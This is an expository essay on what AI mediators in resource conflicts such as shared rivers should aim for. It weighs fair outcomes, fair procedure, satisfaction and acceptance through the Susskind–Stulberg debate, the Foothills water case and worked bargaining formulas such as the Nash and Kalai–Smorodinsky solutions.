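# Should AI mediators in resource conflicts aim for fair outcomes or for agreement the parties accept?

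## What does a mediator do, and what could an AI mediator aim for?

In mediation, a third party, the mediator, helps people in a dispute reach an agreement but has no power to impose one. Diplomats, divorcing couples, village councils and companies that want to stay out of court all use it. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that reads and writes natural language, can now do part of this work, such as interviewing each side, calming an argument or drafting terms that both might sign. An AI mediator is an AI system that does some or all of a mediator's work.

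Someone has to decide what an AI mediator should aim for, because the parties may accept a deal that treats one of them badly or reject one that looks fair. The two problems occur together in disputes over water, land, fish or money, where one side's gain is usually the other's loss.

### Mediation, arbitration and plain negotiation

A mediator's role is defined by a lack of power. The international treaty on commercial mediation describes a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties", according to *The Singapore Convention on Mediation*, an account by the chair of the group that developed the treaty. An arbitrator, by contrast, hears the parties' cases and makes a decision that binds them.

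WIPO's *Mediation*, a guide from the UN's intellectual property agency, traces all the differences between mediation and arbitration to the fact that the parties to a mediation keep the power to decide. A party in arbitration has to convince a tribunal that applies the law, while a party in mediation has to convince the other side, and the two can weigh whatever matters to them, including whether they want to keep doing business together. Either can leave after the first meeting. Parties who negotiate without help have the same freedom, but a mediator can set the order of the talks, carry messages and, if both sides agree, meet each of them alone, where a party may admit things it would never say in front of the other.

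AI tools now exist for arbitration as well as mediation, so it is important to distinguish the two. The American Arbitration Association offers an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. According to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the tool applies past decisions and a rulebook to the facts of a new case and generates an outcome, which a human arbitrator then reviews. As of March 2026, it had not yet issued its first award. That same month, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a simulator that lets one party see how such a decision might go. The simulated decision is not binding, but it may change what that party will settle for, which is something mediators also do.

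People have long disagreed about how far a mediator should go in shaping the terms of an agreement. In facilitative mediation, the mediator manages who speaks when and helps the parties discuss what each side needs and why, and which options they have overlooked. In evaluative mediation, the mediator also judges or proposes terms, for example by telling the parties what a court would probably do, and they remain free to ignore it. WIPO leaves the choice between the two to the parties. *Mapping Mediation* (1998), a law review article, argued that an evaluation by a neutral person should not be called mediation, though it granted that mixed processes can be useful. It criticized a grid of mediator styles by the law professor Leonard Riskin, who later reworked the grid in *Decisionmaking in Mediation* (2003). In practice the styles overlap, and one mediator may use both in an afternoon.

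An AI mediator that drafts or computes proposals needs a standard for what makes a good deal, because it has to rank one draft above another. A person who only chairs the talks can work without such a standard.

### What is different about resources

*Natural Resources and Conflict*, a 2015 handbook for mediators from the UN Department of Political Affairs and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), gives UNEP's estimate that 40 to 60 percent of the civil wars of the previous sixty years had some link to natural resources. Most resource disputes are much smaller than civil wars, but they tend to share a few features.

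Clever trades can often make a limited resource meet more of the parties' needs, and the handbook urges mediators to look for shared benefits before letting the parties fight over ownership. But it says that where a resource is absolutely scarce, there may be no deal that benefits everyone.

The parties to a resource conflict usually have unequal power. A mining company may face a village, or an upstream district may be able to take water before the district below it. The handbook calls mediation a more limited tool when the imbalance is large, and says that mediation is not meant to remake unjust power relations.

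The parties also have to keep using the resource they are fighting over, unlike a buyer and a seller who settle over a faulty phone and need never meet again. Two districts that share a river will face each other again next summer, in a wetter or drier year than the one they bargained over. Tensions of this kind often follow the seasons.

Finally, many of the people affected do not take part in the talks. The handbook mentions women, indigenous peoples and herders who move with their animals as groups that decision-makers have tended to leave out. Because talks that include everybody may never reach agreement, it recommends a compromise in which those who are not negotiating are at least consulted through a wider process.

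### Two districts and a river

In an invented example, a river yields 100 units of water a year. The upstream district values each unit at 1. The downstream district values each unit at 2, up to the 35 units its canal can carry, and any more at nothing. Without an agreement, upstream gets 60 units, downstream gets 10, and 30 are lost to both. At first, the districts can negotiate only over water, not money.

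A party's *no-deal outcome* is what it gets if talks fail. Bargaining theorists call this the disagreement point, and negotiators speak of a BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Here the no-deal outcome is worth 60 to upstream and 20 to downstream (10 units at 2 each). A party's *gain* is whatever a deal gives it beyond its no-deal outcome. The UN handbook and WIPO both treat a gain as the test for signing, so a party should settle when the deal beats its alternatives. The *acceptable range* is the set of deals that leave every party at least as well off as with no deal.

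Some deals in that range are plainly poor. Suppose the districts agree on 62 units for upstream and 30 for downstream, with 8 still lost. Both gain, but they could have had 65 and 35, which is better for both. A deal is *efficient*, or Pareto efficient, when no other deal is better for one party without being worse for another, as is true of the 65–35 deal.

If no water is lost, upstream's share must be at least 65, because downstream can't use more than 35. It can be at most 90, because downstream already gets 10 without an agreement. Both districts gain from any split between those limits, and downstream breaks even at exactly 90. The parties' *joint gains* are the sum of their individual gains.

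| Division (upstream–downstream) | Units lost | Upstream's gain | Downstream's gain | Joint gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal (60–10) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal split (50–50) | 15 | −10 | 50 | 40 |
| 65–35 | 0 | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| 75–25 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 90–10 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Joint gains grow as water moves downstream, because a unit is worth twice as much there. In disputes over several things, they can also grow when each party trades what it values less for what it values more.

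Upstream would refuse the obvious fair answer, half the river each, because it would get 50 units and it now has 60. An equal split would also waste 15 units that downstream's canal cannot carry. Someone who values equality might then propose 65–35, the closest to an equal split that wastes nothing, and upstream could accept that. Upstream would gain 5 while downstream gained 50, so the division closest to equal in water is the most unequal in what each side gains.

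The need for both signatures rules out one familiar idea of fairness but leaves 25 units undecided. Every division from 65–35 to 90–10 is efficient and acceptable to both parties. Bargaining theory has several formulas for choosing among these divisions, and they give different results.

Whether a deal is efficient depends on whose gains are counted. The 30 units are lost only to the two districts. If a fishing village further downstream lived off the water that runs past both of them, every deal "without waste" would take water the village depends on.

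### The forms AI mediation takes

MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* describes how negotiation researchers Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch sort the uses of AI in negotiation by where the system sits. It can sit in front of a party and bargain on that party's behalf, beside or behind the party as coach and support, or between the parties as a mediator.

By 2026, several different kinds of AI system take part in mediation. The most familiar is the chat mediator, which follows a typed conversation and steps in. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested one on a quarrel over a refund. During the conversation, a small model rates from one to ten whether to intervene, and any score above seven prompts a larger model to write a message. *CC-Mediation* (2026), a test built on cross-cultural conflicts, suggests that current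 LLMs are poor at choosing when to intervene, since their accuracy on timing stayed below 33 percent. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that prepares each person before the joint session and leaves the session itself to a human mediator.

Other systems work on the text or the numbers. Some collect opinions from a group, which can be large, and draft a common statement for its members to approve. Others search for a deal. *Mediator.ai*, which its developer launched in April 2026, has an LLM interview each party, then uses a genetic algorithm to generate draft agreements and select among them based on the parties' preferences. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes a method in which each party indicates only the direction in which it would like the current proposal to move, and the algorithm adjusts the proposal without any information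 about how much the parties value what is at stake. Some systems allocate the resource themselves, such as software that divides a common fund or sets each farm's water for the week. Strictly speaking, these are allocators and not mediators, since nobody has to agree to what they do. They belong in the comparison because they face the same choice of aim, and their designers cannot defend an outcome by saying that the parties agreed to it.

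### Four things to aim for

A mediator can aim for a *fair outcome*, meaning terms that meet some standard of fairness regardless of what the parties say about them. The standard may come from bargaining theory or from a principle of justice, such as that drinking water comes before irrigation, or that those who have used a river longest keep their current share.

An AI mediator can aim for a *fair procedure* and leave the terms to the parties. The procedure is fair if each side had its say, nobody lied or made threats, the people who must live with the result had some voice in it, and everyone worked from the same figures. The UN handbook calls equal access to impartial technical information a prerequisite for effective mediation over resources. For a mediator with this aim alone, an 89–11 split is as good as a 70–30 split if the talks met these conditions.

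*Stated satisfaction* is how satisfied parties say they are with the deal, the process or the mediator. Researchers have studied it for years. Curhan, for example, studies what negotiation scholars call subjective value, which MIT Sloan describes as how negotiators feel about the deal, the talks, their own performance and the people across the table. A short questionnaire can collect it, so it is a tempting target for anyone who has to show that a product works.

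The least demanding aim is *acceptance*, which means reaching any agreement the parties will sign. When a whole community has to approve a text, acceptance means endorsement, which people give by rating, ranking or voting.

Builders and researchers often choose one of these aims through what they measure, without much discussion. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a testbed in which LLMs play all the parties to a negotiation and an AI mediator tries to help them agree. One of its central scores is the change in consensus, which is the average level of agreement over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. An LLM judges agreement on points such as shared goals, accepted terms and a cooperative tone. The score is a sensible way to tell whether talks are converging, but it doesn't account for who made concessions, so a party that gives in on every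 point helps to raise it.

Hale and Gratch instead rewarded the human mediators in their experiment for acceptance and efficiency. Mediators received a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 if the disputants settled and none if they walked away. The bonus was larger when the settlement realized more of the possible joint gains, but it did not depend on how the two sides split those gains. The launch post for *Mediator.ai* treats fairness and acceptance as one aim. Its title includes the phrase "systematize fairness", while the text describes a search for an agreement that all parties are likely to accept.

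The aims are easy to confuse because they often coincide. People tend to reject terms they find outrageous and to be happier with a deal when they feel heard. In the river example, almost any mediator would welcome a move from no deal to 75–25, because both districts gain, neither has a reason to refuse, and no water is wasted.

Suppose upstream opens with 89–11 and says it will go no lower. Downstream does not know what upstream would settle for. Eleven units are better than ten, so it signs, for a gain of 2 against upstream's 29. It may be relieved and give the mediator a good rating. The mediation has succeeded by the measure of acceptance, and probably by satisfaction too. Both sides spoke and saw the same flow data, so whether it succeeded on procedure depends on how strict one is about bluffing. The division itself counts as a problem only under a standard for the outcome.

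An AI mediator may well know more than downstream. The mediators in Hale and Gratch's experiment, human and AI, could see both sides' stated preferences. A mediator with the same information about the river would know that upstream gains from anything above 60 units and would still gain by signing at 75. If it proposes 75–25, it has taken a position on the terms, and upstream may take offence and leave, which puts downstream back at 10 units with 30 going to waste. If it keeps quiet, upstream keeps 14 units that downstream might have had, every year the agreement lasts.

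## Is a mediator answerable for whether the agreement is fair?

Mediators argued over this kind of silence long before AI. In 1981 the *Vermont Law Review* published an exchange on whether a mediator should answer for the terms the parties sign. Lawrence Susskind, an urban planner at MIT, argued that mediators should, at least in disputes over rivers, land and power plants. Joseph Stulberg, who had mediated labor contracts, replied that anyone who took on that duty would stop being a mediator. Some of his reasons depend on what a human mediator can know and do, so they need reexamining when the mediator is a machine.

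### Why Susskind wanted mediators to answer for the terms

In labor disputes, people assume the mediator did a good job if both sides like the deal and it holds. Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, thought this standard was too narrow for environmental disputes. A union and an employer both take part in the talks, neither really wants a strike, and they will bargain again in a few years. But a dispute over a dam has many parties, who are often hard to identify, and some of the effects are permanent.

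He listed several ways in which an agreement can please everyone who signs it and still be bad. The parties may miss joint gains and waste natural resources. They may ignore future generations or people outside the negotiation, creating what he called "environmental time bombs". Their deal may also set a precedent for others in a similar position.

One party may also be so strong that the others can only accept a small gain or get nothing. The downstream district is in this position when it signs for 11 units. Susskind objected to such deals partly because they show the community that pressure works and give weaker groups a reason to stay out of the next mediation and obstruct the project instead.

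He proposed seven criteria for a successful mediation, adapted from the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher. The result should look fair to the community. It should reconcile the parties' interests so well that a neutral observer sees no further joint gains. It should fit with past practice and set a good precedent. The process should be quick and cheap and leave the parties on better terms. The parties should accept the agreement readily and keep to it.

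Acceptance is thus one of seven tests. Susskind did not say what to do when the tests conflict, as they easily can. On the river, for example, past practice favors upstream's 60 units, while the wider community may think an even split is fair. He did draw three duties from the tests. Mediators should make sure that absent people with a stake are represented and protected, that agreements are as fair and stable as possible, and that the community understands the agreements as intended and can safely treat them as precedents.

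### The Foothills water project

One of Susskind's cases resembles the river example. In the 1970s the Denver Water Department wanted to build a water treatment plant, with a dam and reservoir on the South Platte River. The plant would treat 125 million gallons a day at first and perhaps 500 million later. The city was paying for the project, but part of the site was federal land, and the dam needed a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had to consult the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

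The EPA and local environmentalists argued that saving or rationing water could make the plant unnecessary. They said the extra capacity would mostly let people water their lawns without limit. They also feared sprawl, smog, damage to a canyon valued for its wildlife, and a second, larger dam upstream.

The Denver Water Board refused mediation in 1977 and again in 1978, when the proposed mediators were professionals from the University of Washington. It then accepted Tim Wirth, a congressman who had already written in support of the first phase of the project. The Board assumed his involvement would work in its favor.

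Wirth began with the Board, the EPA and the Corps, who agreed that the Corps would study the dam and its alternatives. After the study, he called an evening meeting. The talks began at ten, after drinks and dinner, and at his insistence they continued until there was a settlement. He brought in the other parties afterwards, wrongly assuming that one prominent environmentalist could speak for the rest.

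The Board got its permit and the dam site it wanted. In return it guaranteed minimum flows in the river and accepted a stream improvement program, a conservation plan stricter than its own and a citizens' advisory committee. It also paid the environmentalists' legal fees. The judge in the related lawsuits refused to sign the settlement and questioned whether those payments were legal or ethical. A year later the agreement still held, though some people expected the Board to break the flow guarantee in the next drought.

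The settlement did well on acceptance and satisfaction. Most of the parties thought it better than what they would have got in court. It did worse on Susskind's broader tests. Denver's water users and ratepayers had no chance to choose a representative, though the deal might one day leave them short of water. Environmental splinter groups later challenged it because they felt that nobody had represented their views.

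The fairness of the procedure is also open to doubt. Susskind thought Wirth's political clout was needed to force concessions. McCrory, in *Environmental Mediation*, a third article in the same issue, thought this influence came close to a power to compel. Magavern (1988), in *Environmental Mediation*, later questioned whether a settlement reached that way was voluntary.

Foothills is therefore awkward evidence for Susskind, because it shows that a mediator can have great influence over the terms and still leave out the people Susskind was worried about. Wirth was answerable, but to the voters of his congressional district.

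### Stulberg's reply, and how it applies to an AI mediator

Stulberg, in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, wants mediators to be active. His mediator decides the order of the agenda, questions each side hard in private, and tells a union that its vacation demand will not be accepted. But this mediator never calls a proposal fair or reasonable, and is guided by what seems attainable.

Stulberg argued that mediators cannot act for absent people because they do not know who those people are, what they would have said or what they care about most. The mediator he describes does ask the parties to consider outsiders, but mainly those with the leverage to block the deal, which the fishing village below the two districts does not have. He wrote that if mediation fails to protect the public interest, people should use a different procedure.

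Part of this argument rests on the mediator's ignorance, and an AI mediator could know much more. It could use flow records and fish catches to estimate how much water the village needs, or interview every household, which few human mediators would have time to do. That removes one excuse for leaving the village's needs out, but the villagers are still not a party to the agreement. They cannot refuse to sign, and if the system has misjudged what they want, they may never find out. Future generations are even harder to account for because nobody can interview them, though we can safely guess that they will want a river.

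Brown (2000), in *Ethics in Environmental ADR* (alternative dispute resolution), considered representation the central ethical problem of the field. She called it "morals on the cheap" to say that the parties' own interests, seen broadly enough, already include everyone else's. Gerald Cormick, a pioneer of environmental mediation whom McCrory quotes, took the middle position that the mediator should keep the wider public interest in front of the parties without imposing it on them. An AI mediator could easily do this by attaching to each draft an estimate of its effect on the village and leaving the parties free to ignore it.

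Stulberg also thought Susskind was asking for the impossible. To guarantee an efficient deal, a mediator would have to consider every technical solution, learn the values of everyone affected, and project jobs, taxes and population under each option. AI weakens this argument. It was already weaker than it looked, because a mediator doesn't need to know the best possible deal to see that a particular one is wasteful, like the 62–30 deal that left 8 units of the river unused. But computing power can't settle questions of fairness, such as whether 89–11 or 75–25 is better.

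Stulberg asked who authorized the mediator to insist on the right answer, even if it knew what that was. He compared Susskind's mediator to a philosopher-king. His objection doesn't depend on human limitations, so it also applies to an AI mediator, perhaps more strongly, because people will find it harder to argue with a system that is usually right.

Stulberg did consider one way around this problem. The mediator could announce at the start that it will only help with certain kinds of deal, and the parties could then decide whether to go ahead. He saw nothing wrong with that, but said it was more like consulting an expert than using a mediator. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the word "mediator" means.

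The arrangement would suit an AI system well, because its developer can publish the standard and outsiders can test whether the system follows it. But a strong party can hold out for a mediator who favors it. The Denver Water Board turned down mediation until someone it believed to be on its side offered it, and the upstream district has little reason to accept a system known to argue for 75–25. It therefore matters who sets an AI mediator's aim, and whether the parties can choose another.

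The argument from trust holds up best. Parties tell a neutral mediator about their priorities, the trades they would accept and the splits within their own team. If the mediator favors a particular outcome, the parties have to calculate what to reveal, as they do with an opponent. Suppose the upstream party admits in private that it would settle for 75 units, and the mediator promptly proposes 75. That party will be less open next time, and so will anyone who hears about it. The same applies to an AI mediator, because the incentive to withhold information comes from what the parties stand to lose. An AI mediator with thousands of users might lose their trust faster, since they could tell each other about their experiences.

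In the Foothills case, the Board accepted Wirth as mediator despite his known sympathies, which seems to be a counterexample. But Stulberg suspected that the parties told Wirth less than they would have told a neutral mediator, and Susskind's account of the case doesn't rule that out.

Stulberg's last argument concerned plainly wrong deals, such as an agreement between a union and an employer to discriminate by race in hiring. The mediator should ask the parties whether the deal is legal, whether they would accept its principle for everyone, and whether it will survive outside scrutiny and serve their long-term interests. If they still want it, the mediator may withdraw. But Stulberg considered withdrawing a personal decision, like a soldier's choice whether to obey an order to do something atrocious, and he held that the role of mediator gives no power to block the deal. Susskind thought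 mediators should probably withdraw from unjust negotiations, but he saw withdrawing as part of the job.

Stulberg's distinction between the person and the role is hard to apply to an AI mediator. A human mediator has a conscience and a reputation outside work. An AI system's refusal to continue usually comes from choices its developer made in advance, and the system will tend to refuse in every similar case. In effect, the refusal becomes a rule of the role, which Stulberg wanted to avoid. The refusal may also matter less to the parties, who can quickly switch to a different program. Stulberg was still right that refusing to help with a deal is different from blocking it.

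Susskind said that people affected by a mediation should be able to enforce all this by chastising, firing or suing the mediator. McCrory replied that a mediator who could be sued over the terms would have a personal stake in them, perhaps a larger one than any party's. McCrory also argued that private conversations would come out in court, a party could use the threat of a lawsuit to get its way, and few qualified people would take the work.

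With an AI mediator, the lawsuit would presumably be against the company behind it. That removes some of McCrory's worries, since nobody can intimidate software during a session. But the company could adjust its product to favor whatever terms are easiest to defend in court, which would give the mediator a stake in the outcome.

### Neutral or only impartial?

Thirty years later, Stulberg (2012), in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, distinguished impartiality from neutrality in a way that is useful for thinking about AI. He imagines a tenant who stops paying rent because the landlord painted the apartment white instead of the promised dark blue. A mediator tells the tenant to pay, because the law gives no right to withhold rent over paint. The mediator is *impartial*, since they would tell any tenant the same thing, but not *neutral*, because they have already decided how the dispute should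 end. Left to themselves, the tenant and landlord might have agreed that the tenant could repaint the apartment.

An AI mediator that applies one fairness formula to every dispute is impartial in this sense but not neutral. Its developer could truthfully advertise it as impartial while customers assumed it was also neutral.

Stulberg also went further than he had in 1981. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, he claimed that a well-designed mediation process makes its outcome just. He set six conditions for such a process. The parties must be able to choose freely, and nobody may permanently sign away a basic freedom. The terms must be fit to make public. People affected by the outcome must be able to take part and raise what matters to them. The parties need adequate information, and the process must have room for people whose basic values conflict.

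Stulberg concedes more to Susskind than he seems to. On his view, the fishing village has a claim to a say as a matter of justice. He says a mediator should not be neutral about process. In one of his examples, government agencies want to settle a conflict over wolves without involving the farmers and animal advocates. He would refuse the case if it denied them any meaningful say. His rule about basic freedoms also limits outcomes, even though he lists it as a feature of the process.

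Stulberg's conditions do much less to address unequal bargaining power. The downstream district is competent, takes part in the talks and is free to say no, but it can still end up with 11 units. Stulberg recognizes that a stronger party might refuse even to discuss what the other side cares about. He calls this a practical challenge rather than a problem of justice, but that view is hard to accept when the dispute is over water.

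Susskind had also come to put more weight on process. By Stulberg's account, he now held that "good process almost always yields a good outcome", and he used questions to raise interests not represented at the table and gains the parties had missed. A mediator working this way could suggest giving a seat to a proxy for future generations, but wouldn't act as the proxy. A separate AI system might fill that seat and argue for people not yet born while the mediator stayed neutral, though someone would still have to decide what it should argue for.

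The two men never fully agreed. Susskind wanted outcomes to be "wise" as well as efficient, stable and fair in the parties' eyes, and Stulberg objected that requiring wisdom indirectly brings in an outside standard. Mayer (2012), who shared a panel with them in 2011, thought each had kept much the same position for thirty years. Yet Susskind never dismissed neutrality. In a passage quoted by the Kluwer Mediation Blog (2018), he worried that colleagues upset by American politics were ready to risk it, and called it "central to the value we add".

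### Does informal settlement favor the strong?

Some critics object to settlement itself. Brown cites the legal scholar Owen Fiss, who accused the movement for alternatives to court of putting efficiency ahead of justice in his 1984 essay *Against Settlement*. Magavern, then a law student, made a similar charge about environmental mediation. Formal procedure creates barriers, but it also protects people who lack power. Without it, a poorer party may know less, be unable to afford a lawsuit, or need a deal right away. Private settlements can also set environmental standards that no legislature or agency has approved.

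Magavern includes evidence that complicates the charge. Delay can help the weaker side, as when a citizens' group wins concessions by threatening to hold up a construction project, but at a toxic dump it hurts the residents waiting for a cleanup. He also reports that over 90 percent of environmental suits in US federal courts in one year in the early 1980s never went to trial, so the realistic alternative to mediation is often another private settlement, without a mediator. The prospect of a trial still affects what each side can hold out for. In many conflicts over water and grazing land, there is no court to turn to, so the weaker party can't use that prospect to hold out for better terms.

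This counts against a mediator who looks only for an attainable agreement, since what is attainable depends on who can wait longer. A more forceful mediator wouldn't necessarily help. Magavern thought that strong mediators made coercion worse, and he preferred ones who mostly ask questions and let the parties find new options. A computed proposal may not fix the problem either, because a formula that starts from what each party would get without a deal can reproduce the same inequality.

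### What professional standards require

In the United States, the main professional code is the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution adopted in 2005. Its first principle is self-determination, meaning that the parties make free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. It requires mediators to be impartial and to withdraw if they cannot be. Stulberg regrets that it does not require them to be neutral in his sense of the word.

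It does require procedural fairness. A mediator who believes someone's conduct is undermining the process should act, if necessary by ending the mediation. One party may pay more of the fee than the other, as long as this doesn't affect the mediator's impartiality. That rule would matter for an AI mediator licensed by a mining company for its talks with a village.

The code does not make the mediator responsible for fair terms. A mediator breaks no rule if downstream accepts 11 units, provided the choice was free and informed. The code may even make it harder to help, because mediators may not directly or indirectly reveal what a party tells them in private without that party's consent. If upstream has said in confidence that it would settle for 75 units, a proposal of 75–25 gives downstream a strong hint. An AI mediator that computes fair divisions from private interviews risks revealing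 confidences with every proposal, unless the parties have agreed beforehand to let it use what they say.

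## Which division do the bargaining theories call fair?

Since 1950, economists have developed several formulas for choosing among the deals that both parties would accept. The four best known would give the upstream district 65, 75, 76.4 or 80 units of the river's water.

All four theories work from what each possible deal is worth to each party and what each party gets without a deal. None takes account of who needs the water more or who used it first. They also take the no-deal outcome as given, although a different one would change most of the results.

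### Nash's bargaining problem

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) models a negotiation between two people as a set of possible results, together with the result if they don't agree.

In the river example, let x be upstream's gain and y downstream's gain, so each deal is a pair (x, y) and failing to agree is (0, 0). If upstream gets u units, x = u − 60. If no water is lost, downstream gets the other 100 − u units, worth 2 each, and it would have had 20 without a deal. So y = 2(100 − u) − 20, which works out to y = 60 − 2x. Each extra unit for upstream lowers downstream's gain by 2. Because of the canal, downstream also can't gain more than 50.

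The *feasible set*, S, contains every pair of gains the parties could reach. Here, those are the pairs where neither gain is negative, 2x + y is at most 60, and y is at most 50.

Nash assumed that S is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in S also lies in S. He reasoned that two people who could agree on either of two deals could also agree to draw lots between them. He also measured gains in utility, a number that reflects which gambles a person would accept. For now, we treat the value of the water as its utility.

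A solution, in this theory, is a rule f that picks one point, f(S), from any such set. Nash wanted the rule to meet four conditions, or axioms:

- *Efficiency*: no other feasible deal is better for both parties. If f(S) = (x, y), then S contains no (x′, y′) with x′ > x and y′ > y.
- *Symmetry*: if the parties are in identical positions, they gain equally. If (b, a) is in S whenever (a, b) is, then f(S) has x = y.
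- *Scale invariance*: the units of a party's utility don't affect the deal. If we multiply every x in S by a positive number c, the x in f(S) also changes by the factor c, and y stays the same.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: taking away deals that the rule didn't pick makes no difference. If S lies inside a larger set T, and f(T) is in S, then f(S) = f(T).

Only one rule, now known as the Nash bargaining solution, meets all four conditions. It picks the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains, x × y.

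For the river, the product is x(60 − 2x), or 60x − 2x². It peaks where 60 − 4x = 0, so x = 15 and y = 30. Upstream gets 75 units and downstream gets 25. The product there is 450, compared with 400 at 80–20 and 250 at 65–35.

### Why the conditions lead to a product

The river numbers show how the conditions lead to a product, even though none of them involves multiplication.

Scale invariance allows measuring upstream's gains in units of 15 and downstream's in units of 30. If a and b are the gains in these units, the deal with gains of 15 and 30 becomes (1, 1), and the limit 2x + y ≤ 60 becomes a + b ≤ 2.

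If we ignore the canal, the feasible set is a triangle that stays the same when the two parties are swapped, so symmetry requires a = b. Efficiency requires the deal to lie on the outer edge, where a + b = 2. The only point that meets both conditions is (1, 1).

Adding the canal back cuts one corner off the triangle, because b can no longer exceed 5/3. The point (1, 1) is still feasible, so it is still the solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the original units, the gains are 15 and 30.

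The argument also works for feasible sets of other shapes. If we rescale the gains so that the deal with the largest product is at (1, 1), no feasible point can have a + b greater than 2. If one did, convexity would put the whole line from (1, 1) to that point inside the set, and points on the line just past (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1, contradicting that 1 is the largest. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set whose solution is (1, 1).

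The product can also be understood fairly intuitively in terms of percentage changes in each side's gain. At 75–25, a small shift that raises upstream's gain by 1 percent lowers downstream's by 1 percent, but at 65–35 the same 1 percent increase would lower downstream's gain by only 0.2 percent.

### What happens when the canal changes

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition people dispute most. Nash defended it by imagining two people who would settle on a certain deal if every deal were available. He argued that they should be willing to rule out some of the other deals in advance and still reach the same one.

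That seems less reasonable when the size of the canal changes. If the canal could carry 40 units, downstream's best possible gain would be 60, because upstream won't accept less than 60 units of water, and the Nash solution would be 75–25. If the canal could carry only 25 units, downstream's best possible gain would be 30, but the Nash solution would still be 75–25. Downstream would then get everything it could use, while upstream would get half of its best possible gain. Upstream might reasonably complain that it had made all the concessions.

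Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that responds to such changes. It keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaces the disputed condition with *monotonicity*. Suppose new options let downstream do at least as well as before at every level of upstream's gain, while upstream's best possible gain stays the same. Monotonicity requires that downstream not get less than before. The same applies with the parties reversed.

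The resulting rule picks the efficient deal that gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain. If the parties gain x and y, and their best possible gains are m₁ and m₂, then x/m₁ = y/m₂.

With the 35-unit canal, upstream's best possible gain is 30 and downstream's is 50. If each gets the same fraction t of its best gain, upstream gains x = 30t and downstream gains y = 50t. Substituting these into 2x + y = 60 gives 110t = 60, so t = 6/11, or about 55 percent. Upstream then gains about 16.4 and downstream about 27.3, and the water divides 76.4 to 23.6.

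With a canal of 40 units or more, downstream's best gain is 60, t is one half, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is 75–25, the same as Nash's. The two solutions agree when the canal imposes no limit, so the 1.4-unit difference between them comes entirely from the disputed condition. With a 25-unit canal, the difference is larger because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to 80–20.

The Nash solution can also lower a party's gain when the possible divisions become better for that party. Suppose upstream uses any water beyond 65 units on new fields that drain back into the river, and downstream recovers 40 percent of that water. Suppose also that upstream's pumps can't draw more than 90 units, so its best possible gain is still 30. Downstream is now better off at every division that gives upstream more than 65 units. Yet the Nash solution lowers downstream's gain from 30 to 28 and raises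 upstream's from 15 to 23.3, because each extra unit for upstream now reduces downstream's gain by only 1.2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises both gains, upstream's to about 19.5 and downstream's to about 32.6.

It would be hard to explain to the downstream district why better drainage had made it worse off. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party a reason to enlarge its best possible gain, or to exaggerate it, because the division depends on that figure. Downstream would raise its share from 23.6 units to 25 by widening its canal from 35 units to 40, even though it would never use the extra capacity.

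### Equal gains and the largest total

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are scale invariant, so a mediator can use them without deciding whether a unit of gain matters as much to one party as to the other. Two simpler rules require that comparison.

The *egalitarian solution* is the efficient deal that gives the parties equal gains. Setting x = y in 2x + y = 60 gives 3x = 60, so each gains 20 and the water divides 80 to 20. Downstream gets less water than under the Nash solution because it values each unit more and so needs only 10 extra units to match upstream's gain from 20.

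The *utilitarian solution* maximizes the sum of the gains. For efficient deals, x + y = 60 − x, so the sum is largest when upstream's gain, x, is as small as possible. The canal limits downstream to 35 units, so the solution is 65–35, with gains of 5 and 50. Without that limit, it would be 60–40, and upstream would gain nothing.

| Solution | Rule | Division (upstream–downstream) | Upstream's gain | Downstream's gain | Joint gains | Must gains be comparable? |
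|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Largest sum of gains | 65–35 | 5 | 50 | 55 | Yes |
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 75–25 | 15 | 30 | 45 | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Same fraction of best possible gain | 76.4–23.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 43.6 | No |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains | 80–20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | Yes |

To see why comparability matters, suppose someone argues that downstream's value of 2 per unit was on a different scale from upstream's 1, and records it as 1 instead. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky divisions don't change. The egalitarian division moves from 80–20 to 75–25. The utilitarian rule no longer picks a single division, because the gains add up to 30 at every division from 65–35 to 90–10.

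Money is an imperfect common scale because what people will pay depends partly on what they have. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) gives the example of an object that one person would pay $100 for and another $50, and finds it reasonable to award it to the person who would pay more. But if upstream is a poor farming district and downstream a rich city, the city's higher valuation may reflect its wealth more than its need for water.

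If the districts could pay each other, and both cared about money in the same straightforward way, most of the disagreement between the formulas would disappear. The districts would choose the 65–35 split because it creates the largest total gain, 55, and then divide that gain with a payment. Nash noted that in such cases his solution gives both sides the same profit, so downstream would pay upstream 22.5, leaving each with a gain of 27.5. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the same result, and the utilitarian rule allows any payment. The formulas conflict mainly when the parties can't or won't trade the resource for money, which is common enough with water and land.

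### Fair terms or a forecast?

Nash was at least as interested in what rational people would expect to get as in what was fair, although people often cite his solution as a standard of fairness. He described the solution as the amount of satisfaction each person should expect from the situation, and a few pages later as representing the deals that the two might agree on as "fair bargains".

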